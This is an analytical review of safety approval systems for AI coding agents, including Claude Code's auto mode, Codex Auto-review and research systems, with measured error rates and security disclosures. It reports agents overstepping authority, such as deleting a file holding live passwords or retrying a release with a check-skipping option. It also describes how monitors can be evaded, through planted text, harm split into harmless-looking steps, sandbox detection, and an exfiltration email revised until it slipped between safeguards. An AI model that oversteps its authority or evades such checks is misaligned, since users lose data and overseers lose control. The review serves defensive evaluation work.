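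With YoloFS, 35.3% of the 102 dangerous tasks in YoloFS-Ext ended in harm. Harm occurred in three of the 66 tasks where the agent undid changes and in 33 of the 36 where it undid nothing. The agent safely completed 22.5% of the dangerous tasks with YoloFS and 60.8% with Caper, which gave it the reason each blocked command was unacceptable.

Wu and colleagues conclude that something outside the agent should decide whether to allow changes before they take effect. Their test only partly supports this, because Caper's approver used a different model from the agent. With the weaker approver, Caper's harm rate was 33.3%, close to that of YoloFS, so the stronger model may explain much of the difference between the two systems. A clearer test would use the same model for Caper's approver and the agent.

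The comparison also leaves out parts of YoloFS that involve the user. Wu and colleagues scored the staged files before the final review. The full system can ask the user for permission before the agent reads sensitive files, but the version they tested did not. The results therefore measure how well an agent corrects itself, which is only one part of YoloFS.

On SABER, harm was slightly higher with YoloFS (21.2%) than with no approval (19.7%). Wu and colleagues attribute this to leaked credentials. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the two runs used different harnesses, but Wu and colleagues are right that restoring a file cannot undo a leak.

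### Fixed rules for observed effects

An approver that checks effects can use fixed rules instead of a language model. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a sandbox, infers its effects from the system's record, and applies such rules. It also keeps a security label for each file and updates the labels as data moves.

Suppose an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory into the report, and then repeats the upload. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second because copying the inventory made the report confidential. It also blocks the second upload if the agent copies the inventory into the report through several temporary files.

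In tests on two collections of coding-agent runs, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. The scope excludes attacks that break no data-flow rule. It also excludes activity that Tether cannot trace in detail, such as queries to a database running in the background, though Tether can block such activity altogether. Someone must also label the confidential files in advance. Within those limits, fixed rules avoid the variation between language models that affected Caper.

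### Limits of a trial run

Restoring a container reverses changes to its files but cannot retrieve a sent message. Caper therefore disables the network during the trial, which also blocks tasks that need a real connection. Wu and colleagues suggest sending traffic to a recorder that returns placeholder replies, or allowing connections to approved sites such as package servers. However, in a small study, *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) found that reopening a route to an approved service restored useful uploads but also let an agent send secrets there.

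*Cordon* (2026) and *Atomix* (2026) propose holding back external effects until a system has checked them as part of a larger task. A system can easily hold an email until the task ends, but an agent that needs a real reply before its next step cannot continue while the email is held.

A trial also shows only one execution. A tool that behaves differently at certain times may run safely under Caper and cause damage later, when a user or a scheduled job starts it. A malicious program could detect the sandbox and act harmlessly until it runs elsewhere. An attacker could also plant text that reaches the approver through the report, or divide the damage among commands that each look harmless. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to Caper, so Caper's low harm rates do not show how it would perform against one.

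Each system ran each task only once. The 95% confidence interval for Caper's harm rate on YoloFS-Ext is 4.0% to 14.7%. Chance cannot explain Caper's lead over the text-based systems there, but repeated runs could change the smaller differences.

YoloFS-Ext also suits Caper unusually well. Its designers built the benchmark around effects that the command does not reveal, and every harmful tool leaves a change that comparing files can detect. They removed 39 candidate tasks in which a tool copied files and then deleted the originals, because the request itself involved moving those files. The deployment task that misled Claude Code under YoloFS was of this kind. The benchmark results therefore show that observing effects can expose hidden damage, but the benchmark leaves out some cases where the damage is visible and the user's wishes are unclear.

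SABER gives stronger evidence for wider use because other researchers designed its tasks. But Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *V³AST-Bench* that SABER omits vulnerable dependencies and deceptive reports by the agent. Caper's trial run might reveal a dependency that steals data during installation, but not one with a security flaw that nobody has exploited yet. Caper also checks only shell commands, so if an agent overwrites a settings file with its editing tool, the harness has to judge that edit without a trial run.

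## Measurements of approval systems in use

Unlike Caper, approvers in commercial coding agents decide before a command runs. At first, the approver was usually the user, who had to confirm each risky step. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, although they may have more reason to amend a plan than to refuse a routine command. The decline in users' attention to permission prompts is usually called approval fatigue.

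A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of the company's own users let Codex run any command beginning with `python`. Anthropic and OpenAI now let users hand approval to a model, through auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in Codex. Auto mode is the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's current documentation.

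### What agents do without an approver

Anthropic tuned auto mode mainly to stop overeager actions and honest mistakes. In one case based on its incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster. In another, a check stopped a software release, and the agent retried with an option that skips the check.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured how often agents overstep when no approver reviews their actions. They built 500 scenarios, each with a harmless request that an agent can complete without exceeding its authority. In one, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of some live passwords. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. After each run, a program checked the files and the agent's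 actions against fixed rules to detect oversteps.

The table gives the share of runs with at least one overeager action for the three models Qu and colleagues tested in every harness.

| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
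| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

The same model overstepped 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenHands asking before it continues, which did not reduce the share of tasks completed. The measured rates are probably somewhat too high, because when a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the rules had flagged were acceptable. All of these errors came from one of the 24 scenario types, so they are unlikely to explain such a large difference between harnesses.

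Qu and colleagues also ran 76 scenarios with and without a statement of what the user had authorised. In Claude Code, removing the statement raised the overeager rate from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6 and from zero to 17.1% with GLM-4.6. In the larger benchmark, where other features of the tasks also varied, the effect with GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points. Clear boundaries in a request seem to help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

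*SNARE* (2026), a follow-up that generates scenarios to provoke this behaviour, found it in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. Both sets of tasks are designed to give agents an opportunity to overstep, so neither rate applies to ordinary work.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. Reading and searching files usually need no review. Most edits inside the project folder also skip review, because users can inspect and undo them with version control, software that keeps a history of changes. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. The exemptions save time on the most common actions, but the classifier can't stop harm from an exempt action.

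A user's own allow rules can also exempt a command from the classifier's review. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as those for Python, but keeps narrow ones. Anthropic warns that a narrow rule can still allow a command with a destructive argument to run unreviewed, and offers a setting that sends almost every shell command to the classifier.

The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. It first makes a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If this check flags an action, the model receives the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides. Most actions pass the quick check, so auto mode uses the extra computation only on those it flags.

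The classifier receives mainly the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because an agent could argue for a bad action, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed to it. It also removes tool results, the usual source of planted instructions. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier doesn't receive the file's text, but it does receive the tool call that would send the passwords.

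Anthropic also tested the classifier with two other sets of inputs. Adding the agent's explanations and the tool results made it worse at judging overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Removing tool results prevents the classifier from checking facts that appear only in them. If an agent cancels a job that the user didn't name, the classifier can't distinguish a job the agent found in a list from one whose name it invented. Anthropic has since restored some context, so the classifier now also receives the project's standing instructions and, before a command that could discard unsaved work, a summary of what has changed.

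Many of the blocks can be lifted, but only by specific consent from the user. Asking the agent to force-push a named branch authorises the force-push, which can overwrite the branch's shared history, but asking it to clean up a project does not. The classifier also enforces limits the user states in conversation, such as an instruction not to publish anything yet. But the harness may drop that message when it shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

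A separate probe scans tool results for prompt injections before the agent reads them. If it finds suspicious text, it adds a warning and still passes the text to the agent. A false alarm therefore does little damage, but the agent may ignore the warning. An attacker who gets past the probe must still get the agent to propose an action the classifier accepts.

The classifier also reviews work that one agent delegates to another. It checks the task at the start because, inside the second agent, the instruction would look like a message from the user. It also checks the completed work, in case the second agent has followed planted instructions.

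### How Auto-review reviews an action

Codex runs most commands inside a sandbox, and Auto-review reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits, such as a blocked network connection or an edit outside the permitted folders. The sandbox limits the damage even from commands that no model would recognise as harmful. But an agent allowed to write to a project folder could delete source files there without triggering a review.

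According to OpenAI's documentation, the reviewer receives relevant tool results as well as user messages and tool calls, and can look up missing information without changing anything. It could therefore check whether a job's name came from a real list, but planted text can also reach the reviewer.

| Design choice | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most actions other than reads and project edits | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary |
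| Tool results | Removed | Included where relevant |
| Agent's visible messages | Removed | Included |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | Removed | Removed |
| Main gap in coverage | Harmful edits inside the project | Harm within the sandbox |

After a refusal, both systems send the agent a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. Codex stops the turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the retry goes through the reviewer again.

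Claude Code also has an optional sandbox, which users can combine with auto mode. When auto mode launched, the software developer Willison (2026) wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that he would trust a sandbox much more, because a model's verdicts can vary. He also pointed out that auto mode lets agents install packages already listed in a project's files, so it would not stop an agent from installing a compromised version of one of them.

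### Anthropic's error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

| Stage | Ordinary calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

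The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the quick check had caught. The 17% figure is about nine of the 52 actions, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The 5.7% figure is more precise, but it comes from invented cases in which the danger may be more obvious.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the agent tries to force-push, and the classifier treats the general request as permission. In other cases, it treats approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

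Tests by Sharma and colleagues also suggest that the classifier gives a lot of weight to user messages. To test auto mode, they instructed the agent to make particular calls. Auto mode allowed every call when the instruction was in a user message, so they moved it to the system prompt for the actual measurements. A classifier that follows explicit requests should behave roughly like this, but it offers little protection when a user asks for something harmful without understanding the consequences.

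### Why most blocks are false alarms

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 tool calls are dangerous and that Anthropic's March rates apply. Auto mode would block 83 of the dangerous calls and let 17 through. It would also block 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless calls, or about 400. Only 83 of the roughly 483 blocked calls, or 17%, would be dangerous.

With the quick check alone, about 7 dangerous calls would get through, but the classifier would block almost 8,500 harmless ones. The second stage avoids about 8,100 of those false alarms but lets through 10 more dangerous calls. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm those calls would do and how disruptive a false alarm is. In auto mode, a false alarm usually causes a single retry, because the agent receives the refusal and looks for another approach.

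The result also depends heavily on how common dangerous calls are. If only 10 in 100,000 calls were dangerous, auto mode would block about 8 of them, along with about 400 harmless calls. A user who meets about 50 unnecessary blocks for every useful one may be tempted to switch auto mode off.

### OpenAI's error rates

Trębacz and colleagues describe a typical 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval, but they went to Auto-review instead, which approved 713. After four of the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

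To test for unnecessary refusals, Trębacz and colleagues gave Auto-review real requests that users had already approved. It approved 99.1% of them. Some of the other 0.9% may have been correct refusals of dangerous requests that users had approved without reading.

OpenAI had too few dangerous actions in its own traffic, so it measured Auto-review's misses mainly on artificial cases. Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections in three categories: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When Trębacz and colleagues added destructive deletions and data tampering, the share of injections caught fell to 90.2%. They say most of the added misses were not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with Auto-review's verdict.

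Auto-review also caught 96.1% of the attacks in the hard version of MonitoringBench, a test of systems that monitor agents. An attack counts as caught if Auto-review refuses any action in the run, so the attacker might have done some damage before the refusal.

OpenAI's 9.7% miss rate on overeager actions is not comparable to Anthropic's 17%, because OpenAI used artificial cases and Anthropic used real ones. OpenAI's rate also excludes harmful actions that the sandbox allows without review.

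Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and report that testers misled it into approving commands. They also say it does not defend against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or stay within the sandbox.

### An independent test on ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on much harder cases. The researchers, from universities in Hong Kong and Zurich, wrote 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. These varied in how precisely they named the target, how many items they covered and whether the agent was working on a live system. For each request, fixed rules determined which items the user had authorised the agent to change.

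Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something.

| Task | Unsafe actions | Allowed in error | Safe actions | Blocked in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel jobs | 32 | 17 | 57 | 6 |
| Delete stored files | 84 | 78 | 4 | 1 |
| Delete branches | 22 | 17 | 10 | 2 |
| Restart services | 4 | 3 | 40 | 13 |
| All | 142 | 115 | 111 | 22 |

Across all 253 actions, auto mode missed 81.0% of the unsafe ones and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. Of these actions, 93 were file edits that skip the classifier, and 51 of those edits were unsafe. Among the 160 actions the classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

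Coverage therefore explains only a small part of the difference from Anthropic's 17%. The exemption for project edits assumes that version control makes them easy to undo. In these tasks, however, the project folder contained the records that controlled jobs and stored files, and agents edited those records directly when the usual command was unavailable. This setup is realistic for some companies, because they manage their computer systems through files in a project, but most source code edits carry less risk.

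The choice of tasks matters more, because Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised items side by side. In one task, the user's job and a job the agent must leave alone have names that share a ticket number and differ only in the last letter. The classifier does not receive the list of jobs, so it often cannot tell which one belongs to the user. It was also less likely to miss commands with many targets than commands with one, which suggests that it relied partly on the size of the operation. But the four task types were unevenly spread across those two groups, so the comparison is weak evidence.

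The two studies also define a dangerous action differently. Ji and colleagues count any change to an unauthorised item as unsafe, even if the user might not have cared. Anthropic's 52 actions are ones that somebody refused or flagged, so they may be more obvious overreaches and easier for a classifier to catch. Labelling errors are a less likely explanation. A language model assigned the labels, and a person who checked 50 of them agreed with 44. Reversing the other six would lower the overall miss rate only to 79.6%.

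On tasks involving live systems, the classifier blocked more actions but was not much more accurate. Its false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while the share of unsafe actions it missed fell from 88.1% to 74.7%. Auto mode also had little effect on whole tasks. Agents safely completed 42 of the 128 tasks with auto mode and 38 with permission checks off. Each task ran only once per setting, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

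Ji and colleagues warn against treating their results as error rates for everyday work. They tested auto mode as it was in April 2026, before Anthropic gave the classifier more context. The results are better evidence that auto mode struggles when the limits of the user's permission depend on facts the classifier does not receive. Wu, Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness in tests with SABER and YoloFS-Ext.

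### Comparing auto mode with people

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode and human approvers. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work with a coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

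| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the total only to 89.6%, because testers blocked six commands that auto mode allowed. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but people who click through prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach 50.

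The study is good evidence that routine prompts are a weak safeguard. It does not show how well people protect their own systems, because the testers had no code or data of their own at risk. Each tester also encountered only one dangerous command, and its danger was clear, so the study provides little evidence about ambiguous requests like those in the stress test. A programmer may know things the classifier does not, such as which branches a colleague still needs. The study also did not compare how often people and auto mode block harmless commands.

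In March, Anthropic acknowledged that moving from careful manual approval to auto mode is arguably a step backwards. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic's other comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session caused and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The rates also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either mode leads to harm overall.

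### Tests by outside companies

Anthropic also ran a two-week trial with Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. In a retest on attacks that Apollo had kept secret, auto mode caught about half of those it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught.

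The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. This figure includes attacks Anthropic had already studied, so the result on the secret attacks is better evidence that the improvement carries over to new ones. All of these rates come from Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) confirms that Anthropic implemented Apollo's recommendations but gives no rates. Apollo identifies the meaning of user authorisation as one of the main difficulties, which fits Anthropic's account of the classifier's misses.

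Anthropic paid a company called Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios, ten times each. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios beforehand. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would probably be below 0.4%. But if repeats of the same scenario always had the same outcome, the test would provide only 72 independent results, and a rate of up to 4% would still be plausible.

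The same Claude models had an average attack success rate of 0.09% with permission checks off, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about the models than about the approver. Auto-review had more attacks to stop, and it reduced attack success from 19.03% to 5.83% with Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol.

Those figures don't show which approver is better, because the agents used different models. Trajectory Labs also left out the protections built into each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test. The attacks had been refined over several rounds against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, but were not adapted to auto mode, so the test was static.

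Willison agreed with Anthropic that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but asked for more independent confirmation of the injection results. Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*).

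## Incident reports and security disclosures

In a security disclosure, such as Rehberger's account of his attack on auto mode, a researcher shows how a product can fail. An incident report describes an attack or accident that has already happened. Both can prove that a failure is possible and show how it unfolded, but not how often it happens. OpenAI says ChatGPT refuses most of the attempts the company knows of to make it pass on secrets from a conversation, but people seldom publish reports of refusals.

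Many disclosures come from companies that sell protection against the flaws they describe, but the makers of the affected products confirmed most of the flaws below by fixing them.

### An attack written as an office email

Researchers at the security company Radware wrote the restructuring email that OpenAI later published. According to Radware's *ShadowLeak*, they aimed it at Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that spends up to half an hour reading sources before writing a report. In the test, a user with a connected Gmail account asked for research on the day's emails about a process for new employees. The agent read the planted email, found an employee's name and address in another message, and sent them to a server the researchers controlled. The user saw no sign of the leak on screen. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so an employer's network monitoring would not have detected it either.

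The agent refused early versions of Radware's email, which asked for the data openly or claimed that the user had requested the transfer. The researchers kept revising the email until they found a gap between two safeguards. The model tended not to send readable personal details, and the software that opened web pages had its own restrictions. But by the time the request reached that software, it no longer appeared to contain personal details.

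Radware reports that the final version of the email worked in 100% of its tests, while OpenAI reports 50%. Neither company says how many tests it ran, and they may have used different versions of the email. Both rates exclude the failed drafts. Radware was recruiting early customers for an agent-protection product at the time, and it recommended continuous monitoring of agents' behaviour as the more robust defence.

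Radware reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it by early August. The fix allowed ChatGPT to open web addresses only in the exact form it received them. This stopped the original attack but blocked only one way of putting information into a web request. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that one of the same researchers soon found a way to leak data without altering any address. OpenAI fixed that flaw in mid-December.

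### Limiting where data can go

OpenAI uses a check called Safe Url to stop ChatGPT from quietly sending data to outsiders. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a separate program searches the public web and records the addresses it finds, with no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before an agent loads a page automatically, Safe Url looks for that exact address in the record. If the address is there, the agent can load the page. Otherwise, the agent must try another site or the user receives a warning. The check therefore doesn't depend on recognising a malicious email.

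A web address that was already public is much less likely to contain private information from the user's conversation. OpenAI considered using a list of trusted websites instead, but many legitimate sites can redirect visitors to other sites, so an attacker could sometimes use a trusted site to reach an untrusted one. A strict list would also cause frequent warnings, which might teach users to click through them.

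Which actions a filter checks matters as much as the rule it applies. In 2025, Radware found that ChatGPT restricted the addresses of images it displayed, but found no comparable restriction on pages the agent opened itself. Safe Url now also applies to searches and page visits in Deep Research.

The check inconveniences honest users. Some site owners opt out of having OpenAI catalogue their sites, and according to OpenAI's help pages, ChatGPT users must then confirm every link to those sites. Safe Url also does not check whether a page is truthful or contains harmful instructions, so although it could stop an agent from leaking an employee's address, it would not prevent the agent from accepting a false claim about a refund.

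### An espionage campaign divided into ordinary tasks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which the users were the attackers, unlike the email case, where the user was honest and a third party planted the text. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

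The group's software divided the attack into small technical jobs, each of which "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". It tracked the overall attack outside the model and combined the results from many sessions. The operators' claim to be testing defences was plausible, because real security testers do similar jobs with the same publicly available tools. A filter that checked one request at a time would therefore have had little basis for blocking it.

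The campaign showed that a safeguard can't rely on judging each request separately. Anthropic says it eventually detected the activity because it was sustained. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, several per second, and Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. A filter on single requests doesn't receive this pattern of use over time.

Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Such monitoring can stop a campaign, but here it did so only after some intrusions had succeeded, and it covers only one company's models.

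The report doesn't include figures for how many of the group's requests Claude refused, or how many legitimate security tests produce similar activity. Without those numbers, nobody can work out how much legitimate work a stricter filter would have blocked. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, and it recommends in the report that security teams use AI for defence. But it also admits that people used its product to break into other organisations, which a company has little reason to invent.

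### Approvals that combined into a leak

Some software teams let agents respond to bug reports automatically. On GitHub, a code-sharing website, strangers can often submit these reports to public projects. Elad Meged of Novee Security tested such agents in Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own projects, using the companies' default or recommended settings.

Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes one type of failure that Meged found. An agent reads a bug report and proposes commands to investigate it. The harness approves them because they appear only to read information. The agent then posts the results on the public discussion page, as its configuration allows. The combination can publish a secret, although "neither decision is wrong alone", as Meged told Help Net Security.

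The three companies' harnesses had different weaknesses, and the companies responded differently. The table is based on Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, and on the public records of the flaws in Claude Code and Gemini CLI.

| Agent | What the harness wrongly trusted | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | In the last of several findings, every page on a website that Anthropic had approved in advance | Anthropic patched each finding |
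| Gemini CLI | Settings in the project folder, even if a stranger had supplied them | Google required explicit trust for each folder |
| Codex | An instruction file that an earlier run of the agent could change | OpenAI separated the runs in its own project and documented the file as untrusted |

Meged says each of Anthropic's fixes closed the hole he had reported, and that none was inadequate or lazy. But his team also learned from each patch where the new boundary lay and where to look next. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the public record of the last finding, rates it medium severity, 6.0 out of 10. Anybody could publish pages on the approved website, so approving the whole site also approved an attacker's pages.

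OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) describes flaws in Google's Gemini CLI and gives them the maximum severity of 10.0. The agent automatically trusted project folders when it ran without a person present. In one automatic mode, it also ignored the details of the user's allowlist, so a rule meant to permit one harmless command permitted any command. The new version loads a folder's settings only after the user has marked the folder as trusted, and it enforces the allowlist.

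This change covers many attacks at once, but Google warned that it would break some existing automated jobs, in some cases without an error message. Users had to review their own setups, and someone in a hurry could mark a folder as trusted just to get a job running again.

The severity scores describe how serious a flaw could be, and the two records use different versions of the scoring system, so the scores don't show that Google's users suffered more harm. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public projects. Those projects may be exposed, but there is no evidence that anyone attacked them.

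Meged recommends checking an approval again whenever a later part of the system relies on it. For example, a harness that has approved a command as read-only would check the output before publishing it. He also argues that paying researchers for each separate flaw encourages companies to treat a repeated design problem as a series of unrelated bugs. Meged builds agents at Novee that automatically test systems for weaknesses, so the company has an interest in this argument.

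A later disclosure concerned plugins, which add functions to an agent. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not check that a plugin's code was the version a reviewer had approved. Researchers at AIR found the flaw and demonstrated it against all four. Anthropic and OpenAI issued fixes, but Microsoft had not by September 2026. Google had stopped supporting Gemini CLI, so existing copies would stay exposed. Google's earlier change to the trust rules could not protect users from this flaw.

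### Secrets saved with permission rules

An approval can also cause a leak without an attacker influencing the agent. When a user approved a command and chose not to be asked again, Claude Code saved a rule in a settings file. If the rule contained the exact command, it also contained any password in that command. Exact rules restrict what an agent can run more tightly than broad ones do, but here they also saved secrets that a broad rule would have left out.

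iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that the security firm Apiiro found 104,185 copies of this file in public GitHub projects. Of these, 1,122 contained at least one real secret, or about 1%. That is a more useful figure than most disclosures provide, although it applies only to files that people had made public. Apiiro didn't test whether the passwords and keys still worked, but one organisation confirmed that its key had been active.

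Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that when Claude Code creates the file, it also tells version control to ignore it, so developers must have added the exposed copies themselves. He recommended auto mode and tools that scan for secrets, and said Anthropic was considering a built-in scanner. He also agreed with a reader that the same exposure could occur in auto mode. Scanners would help only partly, because two popular ones both missed the secrets in 215 of the 1,122 files.

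### Weaknesses that NVIDIA found repeatedly

NVIDIA's red team, employees who attack systems to find their weaknesses, assessed several kinds of agent over six months. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the agents the team exploited usually had the same problems: too many people could use them, their tools could run arbitrary code, nothing limited their outgoing network connections, and they could read passwords and other secrets in plain text.

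Some agents held one employee's credentials but accepted requests from anyone on the company's internal network, so a stranger could instruct them directly instead of planting text in an email. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to test.

Network limits also helped, which fits the large effect of isolation in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. The limits forced the testers to work through the agent's chat, which slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable. But the testers could still persuade some agents to reveal secrets in the chat. Keeping the secrets out of the agent's reach would have prevented leaks through both the network and the chat.

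NVIDIA found that allowlists and models acting as judges gave limited protection, partly because they usually have to let coding agents run tests and install packages. The testers could also often make a harmful action seem legitimate by supplying false context. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that Adversa AI, a company that sells AI security, found weak command filters in 10 of the 11 open-source agents it surveyed.

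NVIDIA concludes that model-based guardrails do not close any of the four gaps, but it still recommends using the newest models as judges because they are harder to manipulate. These positions are compatible, since a judge may stop many mistakes and crude attacks even if a skilled tester with enough time can get past it. NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it tested or how many resisted, so readers can't use its findings to estimate how common the weaknesses are. It also sells to companies that build agents, and one of the sandboxes it recommends is its own product, OpenShell.

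### Refusing tool calls by default

Default refusal blocks every tool call that is not on an allowlist. According to guidance summarised in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, this is the most critical design pattern for agent security. The guidance's lead authors are Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, and Gee Rittenhouse, who oversees security products at Amazon Web Services and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

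In their design, ordinary software checks what each call would affect and what could go wrong, so the check still works when planted text has misled the model. Unlike a patch for a known attack, refusing by default can stop an attack that nobody anticipated, provided the attack needs an action outside the rules. But the July leaks used actions that the harness permitted, and Gemini CLI's allowlist gave no protection while the program ignored it.

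The guidance therefore also recommends that no single agent have all three of the following: access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to communicate with outsiders. The agent that leaked secrets through public replies had all three. Without access to the secrets, it could not have leaked them, even with both approvals in place.

Johnson and Rittenhouse would also require a person to approve every high-impact action, however confident the model is. This safeguard is likely to work better if the harness rarely asks for approval, because frequent requests cause approval fatigue.
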